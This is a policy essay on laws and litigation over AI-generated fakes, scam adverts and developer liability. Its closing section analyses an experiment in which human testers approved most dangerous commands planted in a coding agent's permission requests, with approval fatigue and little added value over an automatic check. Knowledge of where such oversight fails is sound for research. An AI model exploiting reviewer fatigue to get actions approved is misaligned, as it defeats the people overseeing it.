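Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. A newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints, but a website generally isn't liable when a reader posts the same letter. The section also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. A platform is therefore usually safe from a lawsuit whether it deletes a reported fake or ignores the report. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or content that the platform helped create.

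Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. The Act also bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything they carry.

Neither rule requires the platform to check an advert before people see it. The first viewers have to judge it for themselves, and in the EU one of them usually has to report it before the platform has a reason to act.

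In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice made an exception in *Russmedia*, a case about a fake advert that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that, before publishing adverts, an online marketplace must identify those containing sensitive personal data and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's consent. In *The enforced technical mandate*, Romero-Moreno cites the ruling to argue that the law should move from removing content afterwards to verifying identity beforehand. But sensitive data means things like health or sex life, so the ruling may not help an entrepreneur whose face appears in a fake investment advert.

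### Four duties compared

| Duty | Example | What triggers it | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after notice | US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person shown | Remove the image within 48 hours and look for identical copies |
| Risk management | EU Digital Services Act, UK Online Safety Act | Running a service the law covers | Assess the risks its service creates and reduce them |
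| Labelling | Chinese and Indian rules | AI-generated content appearing on the service | Look for signs of AI and show a label |
| Advertiser checks | Taiwan's anti-fraud law, Australia's draft codes | Someone buying an advert | Find out who the advertiser is and, in Australia, whether it has a financial licence |

The Take It Down Act covers sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images on request, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The person shown must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that she did not consent. This works even if nobody else can tell that the image is fake, because she knows whether she agreed to it. The Act doesn't stop people from seeing the image before she finds it, and it doesn't cover scam adverts.

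Pressure on a site's suppliers can work faster than a notice. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, closed in May 2025 because it had lost an essential service provider. The 48-hour duty began a year later.

Some platforms must manage risks before anyone complains. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year how their services spread illegal content, take reasonable steps to reduce the risk and pay for an independent audit. Britain's Online Safety Act covers far more services and requires them to plan for offences including fraud. Romero-Moreno contrasts the EU's focus on managing general risks with British rules that push platforms to detect fraud themselves. Both laws give platforms considerable choice of methods, so a regulator can find it hard to show that a particular fake resulted from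 a breach.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are more specific. A platform must check each uploaded file for hidden data that identifies it as AI-generated. It labels the content as AI if it finds that data, as possibly AI if only the user says so, and as "suspected" AI if it only detects traces of AI. Three labels are more honest than one because viewers can see how strong the evidence is. India's rules, in force since February 2026, require large platforms to ask users whether an upload is AI-generated, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is. Both systems can miss a fraudster who lies and uses a tool that leaves no mark.

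Checking advertisers avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the content. Taiwan requires platforms to disclose who commissioned and paid for an advert, and in 2025 it fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, for failing to do so. The EU's agreed payment rules would also require firms advertising financial services on the largest platforms to prove they are authorised.

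### What platforms say they do

Most platforms had written some rules for AI content before the law required them. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 27 had rules that explicitly mentioned AI content. The most common approach, used by 25 platforms, was to say that existing bans on things like impersonation and scams also covered AI content.

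Eighteen platforms had policies on disclosing or labelling AI content, and 14 of them had rules for users. Only two, OnlyFans and Pixabay, required users to disclose all AI content. Six, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, focused on realistic content that could mislead people. That focus is sensible, but it relies on the person posting a fake to judge whether viewers might mistake it for real, and someone who wants to deceive viewers is unlikely to disclose it.

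Platforms therefore also look for AI content themselves. Nine said they read provenance data or watermarks, and five said they use detection software. Only Medium, a publishing site, said people review the results. When someone breaks a disclosure rule, the platform usually just adds the missing label. Five platforms threatened repeat offenders with further penalties.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether platforms kept these promises. *Drowning in AI Slop* tested four platforms in September 2026 and found that they labelled only 61% of the test uploads.

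### Undisclosed AI in the 2026 midterms

Political adverts are a useful test of disclosure rules because many American states already have such rules for them. From 2019 to 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require campaigns to disclose it. Most of these laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote.

Disclosure was nevertheless rare in the November 2026 midterms. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them had no disclosure. The true share could be higher, because AI videos are harder to identify when they are not disclosed.

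A video that doesn't disclose its use of AI isn't necessarily deceptive or illegal. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while one advert showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. Most state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and no court has yet settled which uses that includes.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, examined whether such laws change how much AI content candidates use. They ran detection software on websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose and was often undisclosed. Candidates in states with AI laws used modestly less of it in federal races, but there was no such difference in state and municipal races.

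This is weak evidence against the laws, because they aim to stop deception, not routine use of AI. A campaign that stopped making deepfakes but kept writing its emails with AI might look almost unchanged in these data. Gueorguieva and colleagues propose requiring campaigns to report their AI spending and working with platforms to improve their labels. A spending report would miss free tools, but officials could compare it with the adverts.

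### What scam adverts earn

Most of these duties require a platform to spend money on finding fakes. A platform also earns money from scam adverts, so it loses revenue when it removes them.

In late 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. In another, it estimated that these adverts brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta told Reuters that the 10% estimate was rough and included too much, and that the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud.

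According to Fortune (2025), Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. Those below that threshold could often keep advertising, sometimes at a higher price. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one continue. That seems unlikely when fraud can cost victims their savings, but Meta doesn't bear those losses. The higher price might deter some fraudsters, but it also earns Meta more from those who stay.

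Meta also capped the revenue it would give up to act against suspicious advertisers at 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The cap seems to cover roughly half a year, since $135 million is 0.15% of $90 billion and Meta's revenue for all of 2025 was about $201 billion. The higher-risk adverts would have brought in about $3.5 billion over that time, so Meta was prepared to lose about 4% of that income.

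American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* cites FTC figures showing that Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media. Meta owns the three platforms with the largest reported losses. At the British bank Lloyds, 68% of customers' fraud reports concern scams that started on Meta's services.

In The Point, Anya Schiffrin and the economist Joseph Stiglitz call Section 230's broad exemption a step in the wrong direction. They reject the argument that platforms carry too much material to check, because a platform's profits also grow with its size. This reasoning addresses the cost of checking but not the mistakes, since a larger platform with the same error rate blocks more honest advertisers.

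### Andrew Forrest's case against Meta

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, is suing Meta under existing American law. He alleges that thousands of Facebook adverts since 2019 have used his likeness to promote scams, including bogus cryptocurrency investments. Section 230 protects Meta from claims about content that others provide, so his lawyers argue that Meta's own software reshaped and personalised the adverts, making the company a participant.

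In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts, of the federal court in northern California, refused to dismiss Forrest's suit against Meta. According to ThePrint, Forrest said this was the first time a social media company had failed to get Section 230 protection in an American civil case over its advertising business. Pitts said the court needed evidence of what Meta's tools had done, and he did not find Meta liable.

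Much of that evidence no longer exists. On 10 August 2026 Pitts ruled that Meta had destroyed essential advertising data or let it disappear. Meta said it had needed two years to learn that the data existed, a claim Pitts called "simply not credible". It also argued that it never held the finished adverts, because users' devices assemble them. Ensegundos.do's *Sancionan a Meta por destrucción de pruebas en un juicio* (2026) reports that the judge rejected this argument after one of Meta's engineers testified about its systems. Pitts found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm.

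Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) describes the penalties. If the case reaches a jury, the judge will tell jurors to assume, for each missing record, that Meta's tools helped create the advert. Meta must also pay Forrest's costs and cannot argue that he needed its data to prove his claim.

Meta can still ask Pitts to end the case under Section 230 before any trial, and he will decide the request without a jury. The Standard reported in August that he was expected to hear it by the end of 2026.

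Other rulings show how narrow Forrest's route is. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two cases that another judge, Richard Seeborg, decided on the same day in March 2026. Both concerned adverts promoting worthless Chinese shares. In *Bouck*, investors said that Meta's AI had generated some of the text and images, and Seeborg let the suit continue. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs, whose likenesses the scammers had used, said that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, but Section 230 barred their claim.

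The *Bouck* investors then lost in June for a different reason. Seeborg held that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the claim amounted to securities fraud, and a federal law bars investors from bringing such group claims under state law. Another judge followed his ruling in July. That law may not stop Forrest, because he is suing over the use of his image rather than shares he bought. Still, Goldman, a law professor, told American Banker that he considers the early rulings against Meta in *Forrest* and *Bouck* outliers.

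The distinction between making and spreading an advert gives platforms an incentive for changes that leave victims no safer. Meta could reduce its legal risk by withdrawing its AI tools from advertisers while continuing to show the same scams to the same people.

Some plaintiffs rely on Meta's terms of service instead. In a brief described by NCLC (2026), consumer groups argued that Meta breaks a contractual commitment to remove harmful content when it knowingly helps scam adverts. In a filing quoted by MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta replied that it never promised "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content. Seeborg took a similar view in *Bouck*, reading the terms as rules for users and a statement of Meta's hopes.

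The state of Rhode Island also sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company profited from scam adverts and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Santa Clara County in California had filed a similar suit in May. A government can ask a court to change Meta's practices for everyone, but Section 230 may block its claims too if they rest on state law.

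### The risk to lawful speech

Defenders of Section 230 worry that platforms would delete too much without it, because a penalty only for leaving content up makes removal the safest choice. The Take It Down Act creates this imbalance. A platform that misses the 48-hour removal deadline can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith owes nothing to the person who posted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned before the Act passed that 48 hours would often be too short to check whether a complaint was valid.

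Copyright removal requests give some idea of how many complaints are doubtful. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of these requests, mostly automated ones sent to Google's search engine. About 30% were questionable, and in one in 25 the targeted material didn't match the work the sender wanted to protect. Someone reporting a sexual image of herself is less likely to make that kind of mistake. The comparison is closer for a general law against deepfakes, because a politician could use it to report a genuine but embarrassing video as fake.

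Detection software makes mistakes even when no one is acting in bad faith. In the test by Cakiroglu and colleagues, ordinary detectors flagged more than 10% of real political clips. Mandatory labels do less damage than removal, but a wrong label can still discredit a genuine recording.

People often have no clear way to challenge these errors. Gao and colleagues found that, of the 18 platforms with disclosure or labelling policies in 2025, only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal when human-made content is labelled as AI. YouTube has since begun letting creators remove some automatic labels. This makes it easy to correct mistakes, but also easy for fraudsters to remove correct labels.

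### Safeguards against wrongful removal

The Digital Services Act already addresses this objection in several ways. A platform that removes content must tell the user why. The user then has six months to complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body. Platforms must also suspend processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones.

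American copyright law has two protections against wrongful takedowns that the Take It Down Act lacks. A user can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material within about two weeks unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice can also owe damages. Adding the penalty for lying would be simple, but automatic restoration would be cruel to someone whose complaint was true. It would be better to keep sexual images offline while a person reviews the appeal. A political video needs a much faster decision, because two weeks offline before an election may be as bad as permanent removal.

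Platforms can also respond to a doubtful item without deleting it, for example with a "suspected" label like China's. They can hold an advert until they have checked the advertiser.

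## Duties and liability of AI developers

Developers can act before a fake exists, while platforms and banks can only respond afterwards. Some laws therefore require developers to build in disclosures and safeguards, and a regulator can fine a company that leaves them out even if nobody has been harmed. These fines go to the state. Victims can seek compensation through product liability, but only after they have been harmed, and they have to bring a claim and prove it.

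### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People must get the notice by their first interaction with the system, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is an AI.

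This exception depends on the human judgment that the notice was supposed to replace. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, people could hardly tell AI teammates from human ones in text chat, so a developer would struggle to argue that an AI was obvious there unless its name or setting revealed it. A developer would have a stronger case with live video agents like those that Barrington and colleagues tested, because flaws revealed them as AI, though newer agents may lack those flaws.

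An honest company can add a notice cheaply, and the notice works no matter how human the AI seems. But it does little against fraud, because a criminal who builds an agent to pose as a person won't add one, even though he would generally count as the agent's developer under the Act.

### Marking AI output

Developers must also mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read. Article 50 requires these marks to be as reliable and robust as is technically feasible, and exempts tools that only help with standard editing.

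The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, gave developers more time to bring systems already on the market into compliance. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the dates. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fines for breaking the marking rules and for violating a new ban on sexual deepfake tools. For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies.

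| EU duty | Who must comply | In force since | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Developer | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Mark output for software to read | Developer | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | €15 million or 3% |
| Label deepfakes visibly | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
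| Keep "nudification" systems off the market | Developer | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to meet the marking and labelling duties. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the European Commission (2026). The list doesn't include Lightricks, whose LTX 2.3 clips fooled the DF26 volunteers, or the company behind Grok. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU.

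According to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies. The Commission therefore overstates the legal effect of signing when it describes the code as a "legally certain pathway to guarantee and demonstrate compliance". In practice, signatories benefit from more predictable enforcement, because regulators will concentrate on whether they follow the code.

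End users cannot detect a hidden mark without a tool that reads it, and platforms often fail to label files that carry one. A developer can therefore comply fully with a marking requirement while viewers are no better informed.

California's AI Transparency Act covers developers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from January to 2 August 2026. The Act requires these developers to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, though not text. They must also let users add a visible label, and must offer the public a free tool that recognises the developer's own output. A bank or a suspicious relative can use the tool to check a file without waiting for a platform to label it. But a negative result doesn't show that the file is real, because each tool covers only one developer's content.

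### The ban on "nudification" systems

"Nudification" systems turn ordinary pictures of people into nude or sexual ones. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and those that make realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Neither ban depends on whether viewers can recognise a fake, since even an obvious fake can humiliate the person it shows.

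A developer can break the ban in two ways. The first is to release a system intended for making such material. The second can apply to a general image generator, if all of these are true:

1. Users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it.

2. They could do so without significant technical modification.

3. The developer has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

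The regulation's examples of such steps include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse and filtering its output. An imperfect safeguard can be adequate if it matches the state of the art and sufficiently reduces the likelihood of abuse, including abuse through foreseeable tricks.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so it probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. Criminal law may still apply to the teenager, but the AI Act focuses on the company that supplied the tool. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the effects of algorithms, supported the ban because existing laws such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how this material spreads, not how people make it.

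NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too early to judge the ban, but sites that exist to produce nudified images have little reason to comply voluntarily. Developers that do want to comply are still waiting for final guidance, as the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

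The ban covers only sexual material. A tool that clones a stranger's voice for a scam call doesn't break it.

### What a victim has to prove

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, often even if they were not negligent. A lawsuit over an AI-generated fake would usually depend on the product's design, its warnings or the cause of the harm.

Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, explain that American courts usually judge a design by weighing its risk against its usefulness. A product is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost, a test close to Judge Hand's formula for reasonable care. For example, a voice-cloning tool could ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud before it copies the voice. If this cheap check stopped many unauthorised clones, a tool without it would arguably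 be defective.

A missing warning can also make a product defective, but a better warning would rarely help the victim of a fake. The fraudster who uses the tool already knows he is deceiving someone, and the parent who answers his call never sees the warning. Warnings make more sense for chatbots, because the person at risk is often the user.

The victim also has to show that the defect caused the harm, which is hard if nobody knows which tool made the fake. A watermark can identify the tool, so marking duties make later lawsuits easier. But a developer who marks its output is then easier to sue than one who doesn't. Courts could correct this by treating a missing mark as a defect, at least where the law requires a mark.

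### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and does not require victims to prove negligence. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. If a developer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely.

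These rules would help someone whom a chatbot encouraged to take a dangerous dose of medicine, but not someone who lost savings to a deepfake, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data and excludes purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can likewise be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. *Agents IA* also reports that the American bank JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

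The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a victim of a sexual deepfake who has diagnosed depression might have a claim, but humiliation alone would not be enough.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault and causation under national law, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new law in an October 2026 interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Parliament is divided on the issue, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who said: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for physical injury, but a scam victim's loss is financial, and ordinary product law has never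 covered such losses well.

### American cases on chatbots and generators

American courts first have to decide whether software is a product. An influential 1998 summary of the law defines a product as tangible property, a definition that fits apps poorly. But some courts have applied product liability to apps, including a Florida court in a 2022 case about the ride service Lyft.

The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The ruling remains useful to other victims, but it came early in the case and doesn't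 bind courts elsewhere.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that Adam had misused the service.

The *Garcia* reasoning is harder to apply to image generators because the harm lies in the output. A plaintiff can still challenge the design, such as a feature that lets anyone upload a stranger's photograph and digitally undress her. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexual images of her that she said Grok had made, and her lawyers argued that the product was not reasonably safe.

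A developer's warnings can also weaken a victim's legal claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The ruling was reasonable on those facts, since the journalist could check the story and did. But the same approach would be unfair to users who have no practical way to check.

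### Two proposals for making developers pay

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want American courts to hold developers liable for sexual deepfakes. They argue that suing the person who made the image usually fails, because victims often cannot identify that person, who may be a teenager with no money. Section 230 usually blocks a suit against the platform. The developer is easier to find, can afford to pay damages and can change the tool.

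One proposed standard is that a tool should not let people make sexual images of real people anonymously and untraceably. A developer could meet it by keeping a record that links each sexual deepfake to its creator, or by preventing users from making one of an identifiable person, for example by accepting only text prompts for sexual images, not uploaded photographs. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable if someone still got around them.

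A rule limiting image models to text prompts would give more protection to a schoolgirl whose face the model has never seen than to a celebrity it can draw from her name. Traceability may deter a pupil who fears discovery, but it doesn't undo the image. Blocking the image protects the victim better and doesn't require a register of users.

Courts may also refuse compensation because product liability usually requires physical injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that this limit exists mainly to prevent endless claims, whereas a deepfake has an identifiable victim. They also suggest making developers hand over profits from the unsafe product, so that courts would not have to put a price on humiliation. They accept that their theory works less well for political deepfakes, because harm to democracy has no single victim and political speech has strong constitutional protection.

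In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico address the financial losses that product liability tends to miss. They propose sharing liability among the scam's creator, the developer and the platform, and requiring developers and platforms to get a licence before releasing software. They would combine this with the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Platforms could then have to share losses with those firms.

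A rule that splits scam losses among firms would let a victim recover money even if the scammer has disappeared. But fixed shares would weaken each firm's incentive to prevent scams and make a developer pay for scams it could not have prevented. A better rule would refund the victim first, then divide the cost among the firms that had skipped a precaution that would have stopped the scam.

### A criminal's own act

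The most obvious objection to developer liability is that someone else commits the crime. Courts sometimes treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the causal link between a manufacturer and the harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues respond that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable if a child fires it, because the danger was foreseeable.

The comparison fits a nudification app that teenagers can use in seconds. It fits a professional fraudster less well, since he is an adult who plans the crime and will look for another tool if the first one blocks him. The objection fails for harms covered by the new EU directive, under which a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed. But the victim still has to show that the defect helped cause the harm.

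When the law requires developers to mark AI output and build in safeguards before any harm occurs, a regulator can fine them for leaving out either one without proving which crime it would have prevented.

### Tools with many uses

A general-purpose model can write a scam script as easily as a scene for a play. Holding its developer liable for every misuse would be like holding a telephone manufacturer liable for every fraudulent call. It would also discourage developers from adding useful features, because they would pay for the harm without receiving most of the benefit.

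This objection is much weaker for sexual deepfakes than for scams. A generator can often detect from a request that someone wants a nude image of a real person, so it can refuse. It can detect much less from a request for the voice of a crying daughter, because whether the recording is wrong depends on how the customer uses it. Refusing all voice requests would also block actors and people who have lost their own voices.

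Developers cannot reasonably be required to prevent every fraudulent use, but a consent check is still a reasonable requirement because it does not involve guessing what the customer intends. Marking is also reasonable, since the developer can apply it to all output.

### Models anyone can download

Once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer watch how they use it, block an account or install a better filter. Users can also remove its safeguards and share the altered version. Romero-Moreno points out that OpenAI's withdrawal of its Sora video app in March 2026 did not remove the underlying risk, because people could still use open-source video generators.

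The AI Act's marking duty and nudification ban cover open-source systems, although regulators must consider how a system was released when deciding which corrections are reasonable. The new EU product liability rules, however, exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest holding whoever removes the safeguards liable instead, and treating the original developer as careful enough if its licence forbids removal. A licence is easy to write and a criminal can ignore it, so it should not excuse a developer whose filter anyone can switch off with a simple setting. Removing sexual images from the training data is harder to reverse, and the developer can do it before release. The EU test is sensible here because it depends on what people can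 do without significant technical modification.

They also argue that safeguards don't have to be perfect, since a little extra effort will deter most casual users. If 100 people try to make a fake, and a safeguard blocks 80 but half of those switch to another tool, it prevents 40 fakes. Teenagers making sexual deepfakes on impulse may seldom switch, but fraudsters who expect to make thousands of pounds probably will. The same safeguard can therefore be well worth having against sexual deepfakes but nearly useless against organised fraud.

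Websites that distribute models are easier to regulate than the people who use the models. Starting 1 January 2027, California's 2025 amendment bars these sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required disclosures. Copies of such generators would still circulate elsewhere, but casual users would have to search for them.

### Small developers

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testing and insurance over millions of customers, while a start-up may not survive one lawsuit. Lui and Miglionico's licence could create a similar barrier for new firms before they have earned anything. Established companies might even welcome rules that keep competitors out.

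Legislators have tried two ways to address this. California's threshold of a million monthly users exempts small developers, so an obscure voice-cloning service does not have to meet the marking duty. The EU keeps the duties but limits small firms' fines to the lower of the two maximum amounts. A firm with €1 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €70,000 rather than €35 million for breaking the nudification ban. The EU approach is better for dangerous tools, because a two-person company can run a nudification site that harms thousands of people.

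Small developers need cheap ways to comply, such as free watermarking software and published examples of adequate safeguards. Exempting them from elaborate paperwork or licensing is easier to justify than exempting them from obtaining consent.

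## Checking a claim that a human is in the loop

Companies often answer worries about an AI system by promising that a person reviews what it does. The promise can be true even if the reviewer catches almost nothing. EU law doesn't accept a purely token reviewer, but it sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch, so anyone who relies on the promise has to test how many the reviewer does catch.

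### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

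Knowing about automation bias may not help reviewers much on its own. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that over-reliance also comes from a system's design and the conditions in which people use it, and that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address these causes. A reviewer with 400 cases to clear by evening can understand automation bias and still have no time to look for errors.

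Deployers have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms often point to an organisational chart as proof. A chart shows who is responsible for stopping the system, but it doesn't show whether that person ever stops it.

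The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover an ordinary coding agent, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

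### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can't avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the system produces. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that the official guidelines require someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

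Sometimes the automated decision comes before the human one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on decisively, even if a bank employee formally approves or refuses the loan.

The AEPD recommends checking whether the reviewer has the authority to change the result, the training to question it, the independence to do so without suffering for it, and enough information and time. Comparing the workload with the time available can show that a review is impossible. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Over an eight-hour day, that person would have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute.

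Checking that a human is in the loop can't show that the review works. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human involvement meaningful. Article 22 of the GDPR could also change, because the EU is negotiating amendments to the regulation. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

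### One dangerous command among many

The best measurement of how well people decide whether to approve an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent it tested. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what for.

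Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

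The experiment has other limits. The testers may have been more careless than usual because none of their own work was at risk, or more careful because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automatic check.

More seriously, Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check. Real users of Claude Code reject 3% of individual requests, nearly all of which are probably harmless. If the testers had also refused 3% of harmless requests, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.8. This guess is rough because it combines two groups of people and users can reject a safe command for other reasons. But it suggests the testers may have had some ability to recognise danger and rarely used it, because they approved almost everything.

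### What the person added

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six commands that the check had allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

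If either the check or the tester could stop a command, together they would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone caught 89.0% and the tester alone caught 13.6%, so adding the tester to the check would have raised the share caught by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check, and a reviewer who overlooks the same things as the software is a poor backup for it. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 13.6% of the 116 commands it allowed, or roughly 16, but they caught six. With numbers this small, some of the difference could be chance.

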